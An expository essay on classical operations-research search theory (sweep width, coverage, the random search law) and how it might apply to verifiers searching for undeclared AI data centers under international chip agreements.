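# Classical search theory and its application to hidden data centers

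## What a search model contains and where it came from

Search theory is the branch of operations research (the mathematical study of how to run operations well) used to calculate how likely a search is to find its target. Planners use it to decide where to send aircraft, ships or divers. Analysts also use it after a search has found nothing, to calculate the probability that the search would have found the target if it had been there. The higher this probability, the stronger the evidence that the target was not there. A search that had little chance of success provides very little evidence, however many ships took part.

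Classical search theory developed around the question of how to find submarines. The same question arises for hidden data centers, meaning facilities with AI chips that their owners should have declared under an agreement but have not.

### From submarines to rescue at sea

In 1942 German submarines threatened Atlantic shipping, and the United States Navy needed to make better use of the planes and ships it had for finding them. The physicist Philip Morse led the Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group (ASWORG). He recalled in *Search Theory* (1974) that the group's first technical report, issued in May 1942, was a preliminary one on the submarine search problem. Richardson's 1986 paper of the same title dates many of the basic concepts of search theory to that spring. One of them is sweep width, a length that sums up how well a sensor finds a given target in given conditions.

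The mathematician Bernard Koopman joined the group in 1943. He, James Dobbie and a few others then had the job of turning the existing results into one coherent theory, according to *Review of Search Theory* (Frost and Stone, 2001), a history and critique written for the United States Coast Guard. The outcome was *Search and Screening* (1946). "Screening" meant using ships and aircraft to protect convoys.

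The Navy kept that report classified for years, so the theory reached the public through three papers in the journal *Operations Research*. *The Theory of Search. I. Kinematic Bases* (Koopman, 1956) covers the positions and movements of searchers and targets. *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (1956) analyzes how likely the eye, radar and sonar are to detect a target under specific conditions of contact. The last paper, *The Theory of Search* (1957), covers how best to distribute a limited amount of searching. Its summary compares the paper with a chapter of *Search and Screening*, which it still lists as confidential.

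Lawrence Stone's *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975) made the mathematics rigorous and is the modern account that Richardson recommends. It won the Lanchester Prize, an award in operations research (Hohzaki, *Search Games*, 2016). When the book appeared, the Coast Guard had been using the theory for almost two decades. Its search and rescue manual of about 1957 simplified the mathematics so that planners could do it by hand. A computer version of the hand method followed around 1970, and a second program, a few years later, simulated many possible drifts of a lost boat. Frost and Stone are scathing about some rules of thumb that the service added between the manual and the first program, after 1963, which they say contradicted the theory.

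In Frost and Stone's review, the best comparison of searches planned with and without the theory comes from the Navy's hunt for Soviet submarines in the 1970s. For a time, staff planned some searches with a computer program built on search theory and others with the standard manual methods. By one definition of success, 73% of 48 computer-planned searches succeeded, against 32% of 157 manual ones. Under the five other definitions, the computer-planned searches did roughly two to three times as well. The gap is large, but the theory may not explain all of it, because these were real operations rather than a controlled experiment and the program also used data from underwater surveillance sensors. Morse, writing a few years earlier, was more guarded. He thought the wartime theory, though rudimentary, had helped the Navy considerably, but he doubted that many of the later, more elegant extensions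 were in a form that would help anyone conducting an actual search.

### The four inputs and the output

A search model needs a target, a location distribution, an amount of search effort and a detection function. Morse illustrates all four with the example of someone searching a large bookcase for a particular book.

The **target** is the book, including the features that make it easy or hard to spot, such as its size and the lettering on its spine. For a hidden data center, the description has to include the facility's computing capacity, because that determines how much power it draws and how much heat it gives off. The searcher also has to decide what counts as finding it, because a satellite may photograph the roof without anyone realizing what is underneath.

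The **location distribution** is the searcher's set of probabilities for where the target is. If somebody has shuffled the books on a set of shelves, the one you want is equally likely to be anywhere on them. Real cases take more work. When the Navy lost the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968, analysts wrote several scenarios for the accident, put probabilities on the uncertain parts and ran a computer simulation to get a map of likely positions. The wreck was within 260 yards of the most probable cell on that map. Such success depends on good scenarios, and in 1986 Richardson still listed building these distributions from conflicting opinions as one of the problems that needed work.

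Hidden facilities pose a further difficulty because most of the classical results concern what Frost and Stone call one-sided problems, in which the target neither picks its position nor reacts to the search, as with the wreck of the *Scorpion*. The search for a hidden data center is two-sided even though the building never moves, because the owner chooses the location, perhaps with the searcher's habits in mind.

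**Search effort** is the limited resource that a searcher can divide among places to look, such as minutes at the bookcase, miles of aircraft track, sensor hours, satellite images or site visits. Over open water, searchers usually convert it into coverage, which is sweep width times track length divided by the area of the search region. A coverage of 1 means the area effectively swept equals the area of the region, though overlaps and gaps usually leave some of the water unsearched.

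The **detection function** gives the probability of finding the target in a place, if it is there, as a function of the effort spent searching that place. It starts at zero and rises, normally with diminishing returns, so doubling the effort less than doubles the probability (unless the probability is still tiny). Morse's explanation for the diminishing returns is that a well-organized searcher always spends the next bit of effort where it is most likely to find the target, which leaves the poorer prospects for later. The most widely used detection function is the exponential one, known as the random search law.

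Morse reports that people search a randomly ordered bookcase at an effective rate of 100 to 200 books a minute. That rate already allows for false alarms, when a reader pulls out a promising book and finds it is the wrong one. He suggests that false alarms slow the search without changing its general character. This assumption is reasonable for books, because checking one takes a few seconds, but much less obviously reasonable when checking means sending inspectors into someone's warehouse. Richardson's 1986 list of unsolved problems included false targets.

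With the inputs in hand, the output is a single number, the probability of detection. Divide the region into n cells. Let pᵢ be the probability that the target is in cell i, eᵢ the effort spent there, and bᵢ the detection function for that cell. Then

P = p₁b₁(e₁) + p₂b₂(e₂) + … + pₙbₙ(eₙ).

Each term is the chance that the target is in a given cell, times the chance that the effort spent there finds it. Suppose a target is in district A with probability 0.7 and in district B with probability 0.3, and the search would find it 80% of the time if it is in A and 50% if it is in B. The probability of detection is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71.

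Koopman's own list of elements, as Frost and Stone give it, also includes the aim of making this number as large as the available effort allows. A planner needs that aim to choose between searches, but an analyst can judge a finished search without it.

The 0.71 assumes that there is a target, which is why the probabilities for the two districts add up to one. That assumption is reasonable for a missing submarine, but less so for Morse's reader, whose book may not be on the shelves. For somebody verifying an agreement, the target's existence is in dispute. Suppose, for illustration, that the verifier puts the probability of a hidden data center at 0.2. The chance that the search finds one is then 0.2 × 0.71, or about 0.14. Two governments could agree on the 0.71, which describes the search, and still disagree sharply about the 0.2, because it reflects the verifier's opinion of the other party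 before the search began. A separate calculation, using Bayes' rule and both numbers, shows how far an empty search should lower the 0.2.

### Why an agreement on AI computing would need a search

Training and running the most capable AI systems takes large numbers of specialized chips, so several proposals for international agreements would limit AI development by controlling those chips. A draft by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would gather chips into facilities that inspectors can monitor. This monitoring covers only what the parties have declared. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten therefore split the task of controlling chips into preventing misuse at monitored sites, steering newly made chips into those sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

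Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which public information links to an owning company. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden facility, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking chips through their narrow supply chain over trying to detect secret data centers. They expect covert sites to be hard to find, and note that advances in distributed training will let many separate data centers act as one. But tracking works best for chips that have not yet left the factory. Verifiers would still have to search for chips already sold, or at least ask about them. Koopmanschap and Barten add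 that if control over new chips worked perfectly, the search would be needed only once, when the agreement begins. That would suit the classical theory well, because the stock of hidden chips could not grow during the search.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists proposed ways to look for hidden data centers: satellite and aerial images, inspections of suspect sites, documents from suppliers of data center equipment, and open sources such as news reports and social media posts.

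### Chips, power and cooling

AI chips differ in speed, so analysts express a facility's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. In the *Methodology* for its public database of AI data centers, the research organization Epoch AI calculates this number by dividing a site's peak rate of 8-bit operations by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second, the peak rate of one H100.

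Chips turn electricity into heat that has to leave the building, so power and cooling both grow with capacity. The three smaller sizes below come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who use Nvidia's 2024 data sheet for H100 servers. The last row combines Epoch AI's power and computing estimates for one very large site in Texas.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | packaged air-conditioning units; the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container |
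| 1,000 | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers on a roof or a concrete pad |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant |
| about 1,000,000 | about 824 MW (Stargate Abilene, November 2026) | long rows of air-cooled chillers |

For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of installations with as few as 16 H100s, far smaller than anything in the table.

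The figure for Abilene covers only IT power, which is the power used by the computing hardware. An electricity supplier would see the demand of the whole facility, including cooling and other overheads. To estimate that demand at its peak, Epoch AI by default multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else.

The conversion between megawatts and H100-equivalents depends on the date, because chips improve. The 2024 rule is roughly 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Dividing Epoch AI's power estimate for Abilene by the million H100-equivalents it projected there for November 2026 gives about 0.8 kilowatts. The same calculation for Amazon's New Carlisle site gives about 1.3 kilowatts, so the type of chip matters as well as the year. Epoch AI's power estimates are also within a factor of 1.4 of the truth only about 80% of the time. For Meta's Hyperion site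 in 2028, the projections imply about 0.44 kilowatts. At that ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw 4.4 MW instead of the 10 MW implied by the 2024 rule. If an agreement fixed its limit in H100-equivalents, its inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller buildings as chips improved.

There are also more sites that resemble a smaller facility. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Pilz and Heim said their count above 10 MW was probably too low, and neither count includes ordinary buildings with similar power use, which are far more numerous.

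Searching for data centers differs from the wartime problem in three ways that could make the theory fit poorly. First, naval aircraft looked for a submarine over open water, where few other objects resembled it. A data center stands among other buildings, so an analyst can look directly at it without recognizing it. Second, Koopman's treatment of detection relied on glimpses that are essentially independent trials, but satellites photograph the same building repeatedly, and a second photograph of a windowless roof may add almost nothing to the first. Third, people can reveal a data center. An engineer who worked on the site or a supplier who shipped the chillers may tell a verifier where it is, even if no sensor has ever been pointed at it.

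## Sweep width and how it is measured

A lookout usually misses some nearby targets and finds some distant ones. Sweep width, W, summarizes this uneven performance as a single length.

### One straight pass

Take an aircraft flying a straight line past a stationary target. The shortest distance between the target and the track is the target's lateral range, x. By the end of the pass the crew has either found the target or missed it, and it makes no difference whether they saw it far ahead or just as they drew level. If the crew passes many targets at each distance, the fraction they find at distance x is p(x), the lateral range curve. Koopman defined sweep width as the area under this curve, counting both sides of the track:

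W = ∫ p(x) dx.

Suppose a sensor finds 80% of the targets within 1 km of the track on either side, 30% of those between 1 and 3 km away, and none farther out. The inner strip is 2 km wide and contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 km. The two outer strips are 4 km wide in total and contribute 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 km. So W is 2.8 km, although the sensor has some chance of finding a target anywhere in a strip 6 km wide.

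The 2.8 km sweep width means that, when targets are spread evenly, the sensor finds as many on average as a perfect sensor covering a strip exactly 2.8 km wide. If there is one target to every 2 km² and the sensor flies 100 km, the inner strip holds 100 targets, and the sensor finds 80 of them on average. The outer strips hold 200, and it finds 60, for a total of 140. The perfect sensor would pass over 280 km², which holds 140 targets, and would find them all.

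The same argument works for a curve of any shape. With N targets per square kilometer and a track of length L, a thin strip of width dx holds N × L × dx targets, and the sensor finds the fraction p(x) of them. Adding up the strips gives N × L × W targets found. This holds only if the targets are scattered evenly. If an aircraft follows a road and the buildings of interest stand along it, the aircraft will find more than N × L × W of them, because they lie where p(x) is highest.

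Another way to read W off the curve is to find the distance from the track within which the sensor misses as many targets as it finds beyond. That distance is half of W, or 1.4 km in the example. The sensor misses some targets within 1.4 km that the perfect sensor would find, and it finds an equal number beyond 1.4 km that the perfect sensor would miss. On each side of the track, the misses come to 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.48, and the extra finds come to 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48. This method is useful in field trials, where misses and finds are easy to count.

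The two sensors are no longer equivalent if they fly the same line again. The perfect sensor finds nothing new, because it has already found everything in its strip. The other sensor missed 20 targets in the inner strip and 140 in the outer strips, so it would find another 16 and 42 of them, respectively, if its second look is independent of its first. Jack Frost warns in his 1996 guide to Koopman's theory, written for the Coast Guard, that sensors with equal sweep widths are equivalent only in a restricted sense, and that this equivalence can be very misleading in realistic searches. Morse notes that sending a second radar aircraft along the same path in good conditions is almost a complete waste of effort, whereas a second visual observer can still find some of the more distant targets.

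### The definite range and inverse cube models

The perfect sensor in the example follows the definite range model, which means it finds every target within some distance R and none beyond it. Its lateral range curve is a rectangle of height 1 and width 2R, so W = 2R. In a slightly more general model, the rectangle's height can be less than 1. A sensor that finds half of all targets out to a distance of 2R, and none beyond it, has a curve of height 1/2 and width 4R, so its sweep width is also 2R.

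Neither rectangle describes human eyesight well, and in the 1940s lookouts in aircraft did much of the searching. Koopman therefore worked from the geometry of what a lookout can see from a patrol aircraft at height h above the sea. The lookout usually notices a moving warship by its wake. Koopman assumed that the chance of noticing the wake in any brief moment is proportional to the solid angle it fills at the eye, meaning how large it looks.

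Let the wake lie at horizontal distance r from the aircraft, so that the straight-line distance to it is s = √(h² + r²). Its width across the line of sight looks smaller in proportion to 1/s. Its length along the line of sight also shrinks in proportion to 1/s, but the lookout sees it at a slant, which multiplies it by a further h/s. The solid angle is therefore the area of the wake times h/s³. When the target is much farther away than the aircraft is high, s is nearly equal to r, and the detection rate (the probability of detection per unit of time for a target not yet found) is

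γ = kh/r³.

This is the inverse cube law. The constant k accounts for all other factors, including the size of the wake, its contrast with the water, the weather and the lookout's skill.

The next step is to add up the detection rate over a whole pass. In a very short time dt the target escapes notice with probability 1 − γ dt. If the moments are independent, multiplying all these probabilities together gives exp(−∫γ dt) as the chance of escaping throughout. Forrest (1975) sets out this general relation in *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling*, a text from the Naval Postgraduate School. For an aircraft at speed v that draws level with the target at time zero, r² = x² + v²t², and the integral of kh/r³ over the whole pass comes to 2kh/(vx²). Hence

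p(x) = 1 − exp(−2kh/(vx²)),

and the area under this curve is

W = 2√(2πkh/v).

Because of the square root, doubling the speed cuts W by only about 30%. A lookout with a sweep width of 10 km at 200 km/h would have a sweep width of about 7.1 km at 400 km/h. The faster aircraft would still sweep more area per hour, roughly 2,800 km² against 2,000, but it would miss more of the ships it passed. Morse shows that replacing one lookout with n independent lookouts multiplies k by n, so it takes four lookouts to double W. Morse also assumes that the lookout watches only the half of the sea ahead, which halves the exponent and makes his W smaller than Koopman's by a factor of √2.

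Flying higher also increases W up to a certain height, then reduces it. The formula for p(x) misses this reduction because it replaces s with r, which makes a lookout certain to spot a ship directly below. With the exact distance, the exponent is 2kh/(v(h² + x²)), and the chance of seeing a ship directly below falls as the aircraft climbs.

The table sets the two models side by side for sensors with the same W.

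| Distance from the track | Definite range | Inverse cube |
|---|---|---|
| W/4 | 1 | 0.72 |
| W/2 | 1 (the edge of the strip) | 0.27 |
| W | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2W | 0 | 0.02 |

Integrating the inverse cube curve shows that about 30% of the targets found on a pass lie more than W/2 from the track. A definite range sensor with the same sweep width finds no targets beyond that distance.

Search and rescue planners used the inverse cube model for about fifty years, although most of their searches were not for warships. In his guide, Frost concedes that Koopman's assumptions are clearly invalid for the vast majority of rescue searches. He judges that the model predicts results surprisingly well for fairly large objects in ideal conditions, but is generally too optimistic when the object is small or the conditions are poor. The model's great advantage was that it rested on some physical account of seeing.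 Improving that account would take a lot of data, and Frost estimates that measuring W directly would take orders of magnitude less.

### Trials with placed targets

Morse gives a recipe for measuring W. The organizers mark out a long band of width D, at least three times their best guess at W, with a straight course down the middle. They place T dummy targets throughout the band, fairly evenly but without a pattern that anyone could guess. An observer then travels the course and reports the position of every target seen. After the organizers strike out the false alarms, n true detections remain, and the estimate is

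W = nD/T.

This reverses the equal-detections argument. An observer who finds a quarter of the targets in the band detects as many as a perfect sensor covering a quarter of its width. If the observer detected 14 of 60 targets in a band 6 km wide (invented figures), W would be 14 × 6/60 = 1.4 km.

Fourteen detections are too few for a reliable estimate. Morse considers estimates from fewer than about 20 detections inaccurate, and recommends sending more observers, without telling them what the others found, until the total reaches 100 or more. Estimating the shape of the lateral range curve takes 500 to 1,000 detections, because each distance band needs enough detections of its own.

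Morse insists on realistic conditions because, in the Second World War, the usual sweep width of radar aircraft hunting German submarines was between a half and a third of what the radar's manufacturer had claimed from laboratory tests. The manufacturer had tested a perfectly tuned set with an expert operator, while the Navy had tired crews and worn equipment. Search plans based on the manufacturer's figure would have left large gaps between the aircraft's tracks. Forrest adds that a laboratory test may force an operator to decide after a single look, whereas in a real search the same operator can wait for several looks before reporting anything, so the test measures a different decision.

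In 1978 the Coast Guard began a series of visual detection experiments at sea to improve the guidance in the national search and rescue manual. Edwards, Mazour and colleagues report in *Analysis of Visual Detection Performance (Fall 1978 Experiment)* that the first ran from 11 September to 6 October in Block Island Sound, off the coast of Rhode Island. Crews searched for objects under various conditions while the organizers recorded the distances at which they found them. Quincy Robe, who ran more than a dozen of the experiments, put the tables of sweep widths into the manual and later extended them to radar and night vision goggles. According to Frost's guide, however, planners kept applying the measured widths as if the inverse cube curve were valid everywhere. Planners also need the shape of the curve to decide how closely to space the tracks, and a measured W gives only the area under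 it.

Searchers on land went without such measurements for much longer. Cooper, Frost and Robe (2003), in *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, found no sign that anyone had made a comprehensive attempt to apply the theory to land searches, and called for sweep width experiments. Robe and Frost had already tested a cheap method, which they described in *A Method for Determining Effective Sweep Widths For Land Searches* (2002). They placed 12 fluorescent orange gloves and 9 black garbage bags filled with balloons at random along a 2.25 km track through woods in West Virginia. Thirty-two volunteers walked the track, and each had one chance to find each object, which made 384 "detection opportunities" for gloves and 288 for bags. Robe and Frost estimated W both from the area under the lateral range curve and from the crossing point, the distance within which searchers missed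 as many objects as they found beyond it.

*Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue* (Koester, Cooper and colleagues, 2004) reports five more experiments in different kinds of terrain. They used adult-sized dummies in high-, medium- and low-visibility colors, along with small objects, such as a hat, that a lost person might leave behind. The number of detection opportunities ranged from 128 to 434, and the estimates of W stabilized after about 100. The largest sweep width was 142 meters, for a high-visibility dummy in a Virginia forest in winter. The smallest for an adult-sized dummy was 17 meters, for a low-visibility one in dense forest in Washington State. The dummy and the forest both differed, so the eightfold gap does not measure the effect of either one. The small bright objects allow a fairer comparison of places, and their W was 8 meters in Washington and 20 meters in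 California.

The searchers had almost nine years' experience on average and had taken part in 47 searches, but more experienced searchers did not find more. Height, color vision, morale and tiredness all had large effects on W. Walking speed had no effect between 1 and 3 km/h, whereas a visual model in which W varies with the inverse square root of speed, as it does under the inverse cube law, predicts that W falls by about 42% when speed triples. This is only weak evidence against the law, since Koopman derived it for aircraft over open water, and in thick woods the next tree may hide a glove from a walker at any speed. But it is a good reason to test the formula before using it in a new setting.

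The sweep width W therefore depends on the sensor, the target and the search conditions. A manufacturer can state a camera's resolution, but its sweep width is undefined until someone specifies the target, the weather and who will examine the pictures.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *A Simple Guide to Conducting Ground Search and Rescue Detection Experiments* calls field trials the only way to determine W. Later work qualifies this slightly. Using ten land experiments in North America, Chiacchia, Frost and colleagues found a robust correlation between W and the range at which searchers can detect the object (*Use of the Visual Range of Detection to Estimate Effective Sweep Width*, 2014). A planner can measure that range on the spot and use the correlation from those experiments to estimate W without a new formal trial.

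### Estimating sweep width from sightings alone

Ecologists face the same problem but have no placed targets. To count deer, for example, an observer walks straight lines through a forest and records the distance from the line to each animal seen. Ecologists cannot use W = nD/T because the total number of animals is unknown. A method called distance sampling uses the pattern of the recorded distances instead.

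If the animals are evenly scattered with respect to the line, there are as many between 80 and 100 meters away as between 0 and 20, so any drop in sightings with distance must come from the observer missing more animals. The recorded distances therefore give the shape of the lateral range curve but not its height, because an observer who missed half the animals at every distance would record the same pattern with half as many entries. Distance sampling sets the height, usually by assuming that the observer sees every animal on the line itself, so p(0) = 1.

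Suppose an observer walks 50 km and sees 60 deer, 24 of them within 20 meters of the line walked. If the observer missed almost no deer within that distance, an observer with perfect sight would see about 24 more in each further 20 meters, and so would count 60 within 50 meters of the line. Ecologists call this 50 meters the effective strip width, which usually counts one side only. The sweep width counts both sides, so it is 100 meters. The area effectively swept is 0.1 km × 50 km = 5 km², and the estimated density is 60 / 5 = 12 deer per square kilometer.

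Now suppose the observer sees only half the deer on the line. The true sweep width is 50 meters and the true density is 24 per square kilometer, but the recorded distances look the same. This is a serious obstacle when the targets are hidden data centers, because an intelligence agency might have a list of the facilities it has found but could not assume that it recognizes every facility directly under the satellite's track. Some may pass for warehouses.

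### Targets that signal only now and then

So far we have assumed that the target is detectable throughout the searcher's pass. Some targets are detectable only intermittently, such as a submerged submarine that occasionally raises its periscope. Brintzenhofe derives W for this case in *Deriving Effective Sweep Width for Intermittent Signals*. The searcher can detect such a target only if it emits a signal while within range, so detection depends on the timing of signals as well as on distance.

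Let R be the distance at which the sensor can pick up a signal, v the relative speed of target and sensor, and λ the average number of signals per hour. A target that passes at lateral range x stays within range for a time 2√(R² − x²)/v. If the signals come at random, the chance of at least one in that time is

p(x) = 1 − exp(−2λ√(R² − x²)/v),

for x up to R, and W is again the area under the curve. When signals are frequent, p(x) is close to 1 almost everywhere within range and W approaches 2R, the definite range value. When they are rare, the formula simplifies to W ≈ πλR²/v. A sensor with twice the range then has four times the sweep width, because a longer range also gives the target more time to signal. Halving the number of signals halves W.

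Regular signals are easier to detect than random ones with the same average rate, because random signals sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps. Brintzenhofe models the whole range from random to perfectly regular signals with a family of probability distributions. He also cautiously assumes that if a sensor misses one signal at a given distance, it will miss an identical signal from the same distance. Weather and background noise often persist for hours, so a second signal may add little to the chance of detection.

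His worked example is a rowboat drifting at 4 knots at night past an infrared sensor. The sensor can detect a faint light on the stern at 1.5 nautical miles, so the light alone gives a sweep width of 3 nautical miles. The rower also lights a cigarette about once an hour, at fairly regular intervals, and the sensor can detect the flame at 3 nautical miles. Together, the two signals give a sweep width of 5.36 nautical miles. Two such sensors in a channel 20 nautical miles wide would detect the boat with probability 0.536, compared with 0.3 if the rower did not smoke.

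The cigarette adds so much to the sweep width because the boat is slow and can spend up to an hour and a half within range of the flame. For a boat moving at 40 knots with the same two signals, Brintzenhofe's method gives a sweep width of only about 3.3 nautical miles.

A satellite passes over a data center in seconds, so it is much closer to the fast case. Heat from the cooling equipment shows only while the chips are running, and a delivery of chillers may happen only once. If a signal is present a quarter of the time, and its timing is unrelated to the satellite's schedule, a single image has a one-in-four chance of coinciding with it, and W is a quarter of what it would be for a constant signal. An owner who knows the schedule could time the signal to reduce W further.

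### What a trial for hidden facilities would need

A sweep width trial for hidden data centers would first have to define what counts as a detection opportunity. On a forest track this is easy, because each searcher passes each glove once. It is harder for other kinds of search. The U.S. Coast Guard guide says a trial with air-scent dogs would need a different design, with a real person as the target, a GPS record of where each dog went, and careful definitions of the detection opportunity and the lateral range. For a satellite, the obvious opportunity is one usable image of the site. Distance from the satellite's track probably matters less than cloud, viewing angle and what is on the roof, so the lateral range curve would be roughly a low rectangle. If images cover a strip 10 km wide and analysts recognize 20% of the hidden facilities in them (again invented figures), W is 2 km.

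That 20% could mean that each facility has a one-in-five chance of being recognized in each image, or that a fifth of the facilities are recognizable every time and the rest never. W is the same in both cases for a single pass, but further passes would help a great deal in the first case and not at all in the second. A useful trial would therefore have to show analysts several images of the same facilities, taken on different dates, and keep the results for each facility separate.

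The second requirement is enough different targets. The land experiments used dummies that cost one to four dollars apiece, but building dozens of data centers for a test is impractical. Having many analysts look at a few sites would produce plenty of detection opportunities, as it did with the gloves, but data centers vary more than gloves do. A hundred analysts examining four buildings would give a precise estimate for those buildings but not for data centers in general. If the true recognition probability is 0.3, estimating it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 80 different facilities (by the usual formula for a proportion). With 10 facilities, the margin is nearly 0.3, which makes the estimate almost useless.

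Organizers could use existing data centers whose owners agreed to take part, but most of these owners have not tried to hide them. A trial on such sites would overstate W for concealed data centers, much as the radar manufacturer's tests did. A team would therefore need to make some of the sites hard to recognize, and the analysts must not know which ones or how many.

Finally, the trial needs many ordinary buildings so that the organizers can count false alarms. Morse's procedure discards false alarms, and Forrest notes that search models often ignore the time spent on them. But an analyst who flags every large building with cooling equipment will find nearly all the data centers. In the signal detection theory that Forrest describes, every detection probability is paired with a false alarm probability, and loosening the standard of proof raises both. A sweep width for hidden facilities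 would therefore mean little unless the organizers also reported how many ordinary buildings the analysts flagged.

It is unclear whether anyone has published a trial that meets these conditions. Tests of image classifiers on known data centers provide part of the needed data, because they measure how often software recognizes an undisguised facility. The sweep widths measured for gloves, dummies and boats cannot be used for data centers, but the experimental method still applies, as does the finding that equipment tends to perform worse in the field than its maker expects.

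## The exponential law of random search

Sweep width describes a single pass, but most searches consist of many passes over a region. The planner wants the probability that at least one pass finds a target somewhere in the region. The oldest formula for this probability is the random search law, which uses only the sweep width W, the track length L and the region's area A.

### Coverage

Coverage is the area effectively swept as a fraction of the region's area:

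z = WL/A.

An aircraft with a sweep width W of 2 km that flies 500 km sweeps 1,000 km². Its coverage z is 1 in a region of 1,000 km² and 0.25 in a region of 4,000 km². If the tracks are parallel and S kilometers apart, each kilometer of track accounts for S square kilometers of the region, so z is W/S.

Coverage is an average over the whole region. An aircraft could reach a coverage of 1 by passing once over everything or by passing twice over one half, and its chance of finding the target would differ between the two. To calculate that chance from coverage, we have to specify how the searcher arranges the track.

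### Deriving the law

Koopman's derivation, which Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, quotes before criticizing it, makes three assumptions:

- The target is equally likely to be anywhere in A. (Koopman's wording leaves open whether it moves, but here it stays still.)
- The searcher's path is random, in the sense that its pieces, unless they are close together, lie independently of one another in the region.
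- Detection is local to the sensor. On any piece of the path, the sensor always finds a target within W/2 of the track and never finds one beyond that distance.

Now cut the track into n equal pieces of length L/n. If each piece is nearly straight and much longer than the sensor's range, it sweeps a strip of area WL/n. The chance that the target lies in this strip is WL/(nA), so the chance that the piece misses it is 1 − WL/(nA). Because the pieces are independent, the chance that all of them miss is the product

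(1 − WL/(nA))ⁿ = (1 − z/n)ⁿ.

As n grows, this product approaches exp(−z), and the probability of detection becomes

P = 1 − exp(−WL/A) = 1 − exp(−z).

At a coverage of 1, a single piece would sweep the entire region and be certain to find the target. Two independent pieces, each sweeping half the region, may overlap, so the probability of detection falls to 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. It is 0.65 with ten pieces and approaches 0.63 as the number of pieces grows. The probability falls only because the pieces overlap. In the limit, the sensor misses about 37% of the region, sweeps another 37% exactly once, and sweeps the remaining 26% at least twice.

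Morse derives the same formula from separate glimpses instead of a track. A person's eyes rest on one spot for a quarter to half a second, then jump to another. If each glimpse is aimed at random and has a small probability g of catching the target, then n independent glimpses find it with probability 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ, which is very close to 1 − exp(−ng). The product ng corresponds to coverage.

### What happens when an assumption fails

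**The target's location.** A strip placed at random is as likely to cover one point as another, so if the searcher spreads the track evenly, P is the same wherever the target is, except near the edge of the region. It therefore hardly matters whether the target is equally likely to be everywhere. An owner who picks the location carefully also gains little, as long as they cannot predict the track.

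The assumption matters when coverage is uneven. Suppose a target is in the north of a region with probability 0.8 and in the equally large south with probability 0.2. An even coverage of 1 finds it with probability 0.63. Moving effort north, so that coverage is 1.5 there and 0.5 in the south, raises this probability to 0.70. The reverse allocation lowers it to 0.47. If there is a 30% chance that the target is outside the region, all three detection probabilities must be multiplied by 0.7.

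A searcher who is wrong about the 0.8 will also be wrong about P. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) examines this gap for the uniformly optimal plan, which is the best plan at every moment according to the searcher's own location distribution. The true probability of detection under such a plan still approaches 1 as the effort grows without limit, but this doesn't guarantee a high probability of detection on a fixed budget.

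**Independent pieces of track.** Shubert criticized the assumption that the pieces of track are independent. Koopman did not require neighboring pieces to be independent, so the pieces cannot be too short. But as n grows without limit, the pieces become arbitrarily short. The limit would be valid only if the searcher's positions at any two moments were independent, however close together the moments were. Such a searcher would have to jump about the region instead of traveling through it.

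The contradiction is a bigger problem for the proof than for the detection probability it yields. A planner does not need to take n to infinity, because 20 independent pieces at a coverage of 1 already give a probability of 0.64, close to the limit of 0.63. The law should therefore be a good approximation when the track consists of many long pieces that are mostly independent of one another.

The random search law can be a very poor approximation when the searcher lingers. Shubert replaced the independent pieces of the path with a Wiener process, the continuous version of a random walk, in which the searcher is always as likely to turn back as to go on. He studied a one-dimensional region, such as a narrow strait. At first, P grows with the square root of time, so doubling it takes four times as long, because the searcher keeps recrossing water already searched. The average time to find the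 target grows roughly as the square of the region's length. Under the random search law, the average time is A/(Wv) for a searcher moving at speed v, so it only doubles when the region doubles in size. Shubert concedes that no real craft could follow the infinitely jagged path of a Wiener process. Still, two searchers with the same sensor can both move at random and have very different chances of success.

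Dependence between the pieces can also help. A searcher who deliberately keeps the tracks apart avoids overlap, and does better than the law predicts.

**Local detection.** Koopman's assumption of an all-or-nothing sensor simplifies the derivation but isn't necessary. Morse shows that a searcher covering a short piece of track of length ΔL detects the target with probability WΔL/A, where W is the area under the lateral range curve. The curve's shape doesn't matter because the target is equally likely to lie at any distance from the piece of track.

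The assumption that the sensor has a short range is harder to drop. If the sensor can see nearly across the region, much of its sweep falls outside the boundary and separate pieces of track cover the same ground, so P falls below 1 − exp(−z). Some sources of information, such as a country's electricity accounts, have no location. They may reveal a data center, but they provide no track length to put into the formula.

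Coverage is proportional to W, so an error in W causes the same proportional error in coverage. If W is half of what the planner believes, a planned coverage of 1 is really 0.5, and P is 0.39 instead of 0.63. The law also depends on each pass being an independent chance of detection. If some targets are harder to detect than others, a miss on one pass makes a miss on the next more likely, and P rises more slowly.

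### Three curves compared

With a perfect sensor and strips that never overlap, the detection probability P equals the coverage z until z reaches 1, when the searcher has seen the whole area. Random search gives P = 1 − exp(−z). A search along parallel, evenly spaced tracks with a realistic sensor, for which Koopman used the inverse cube model, falls between the two.

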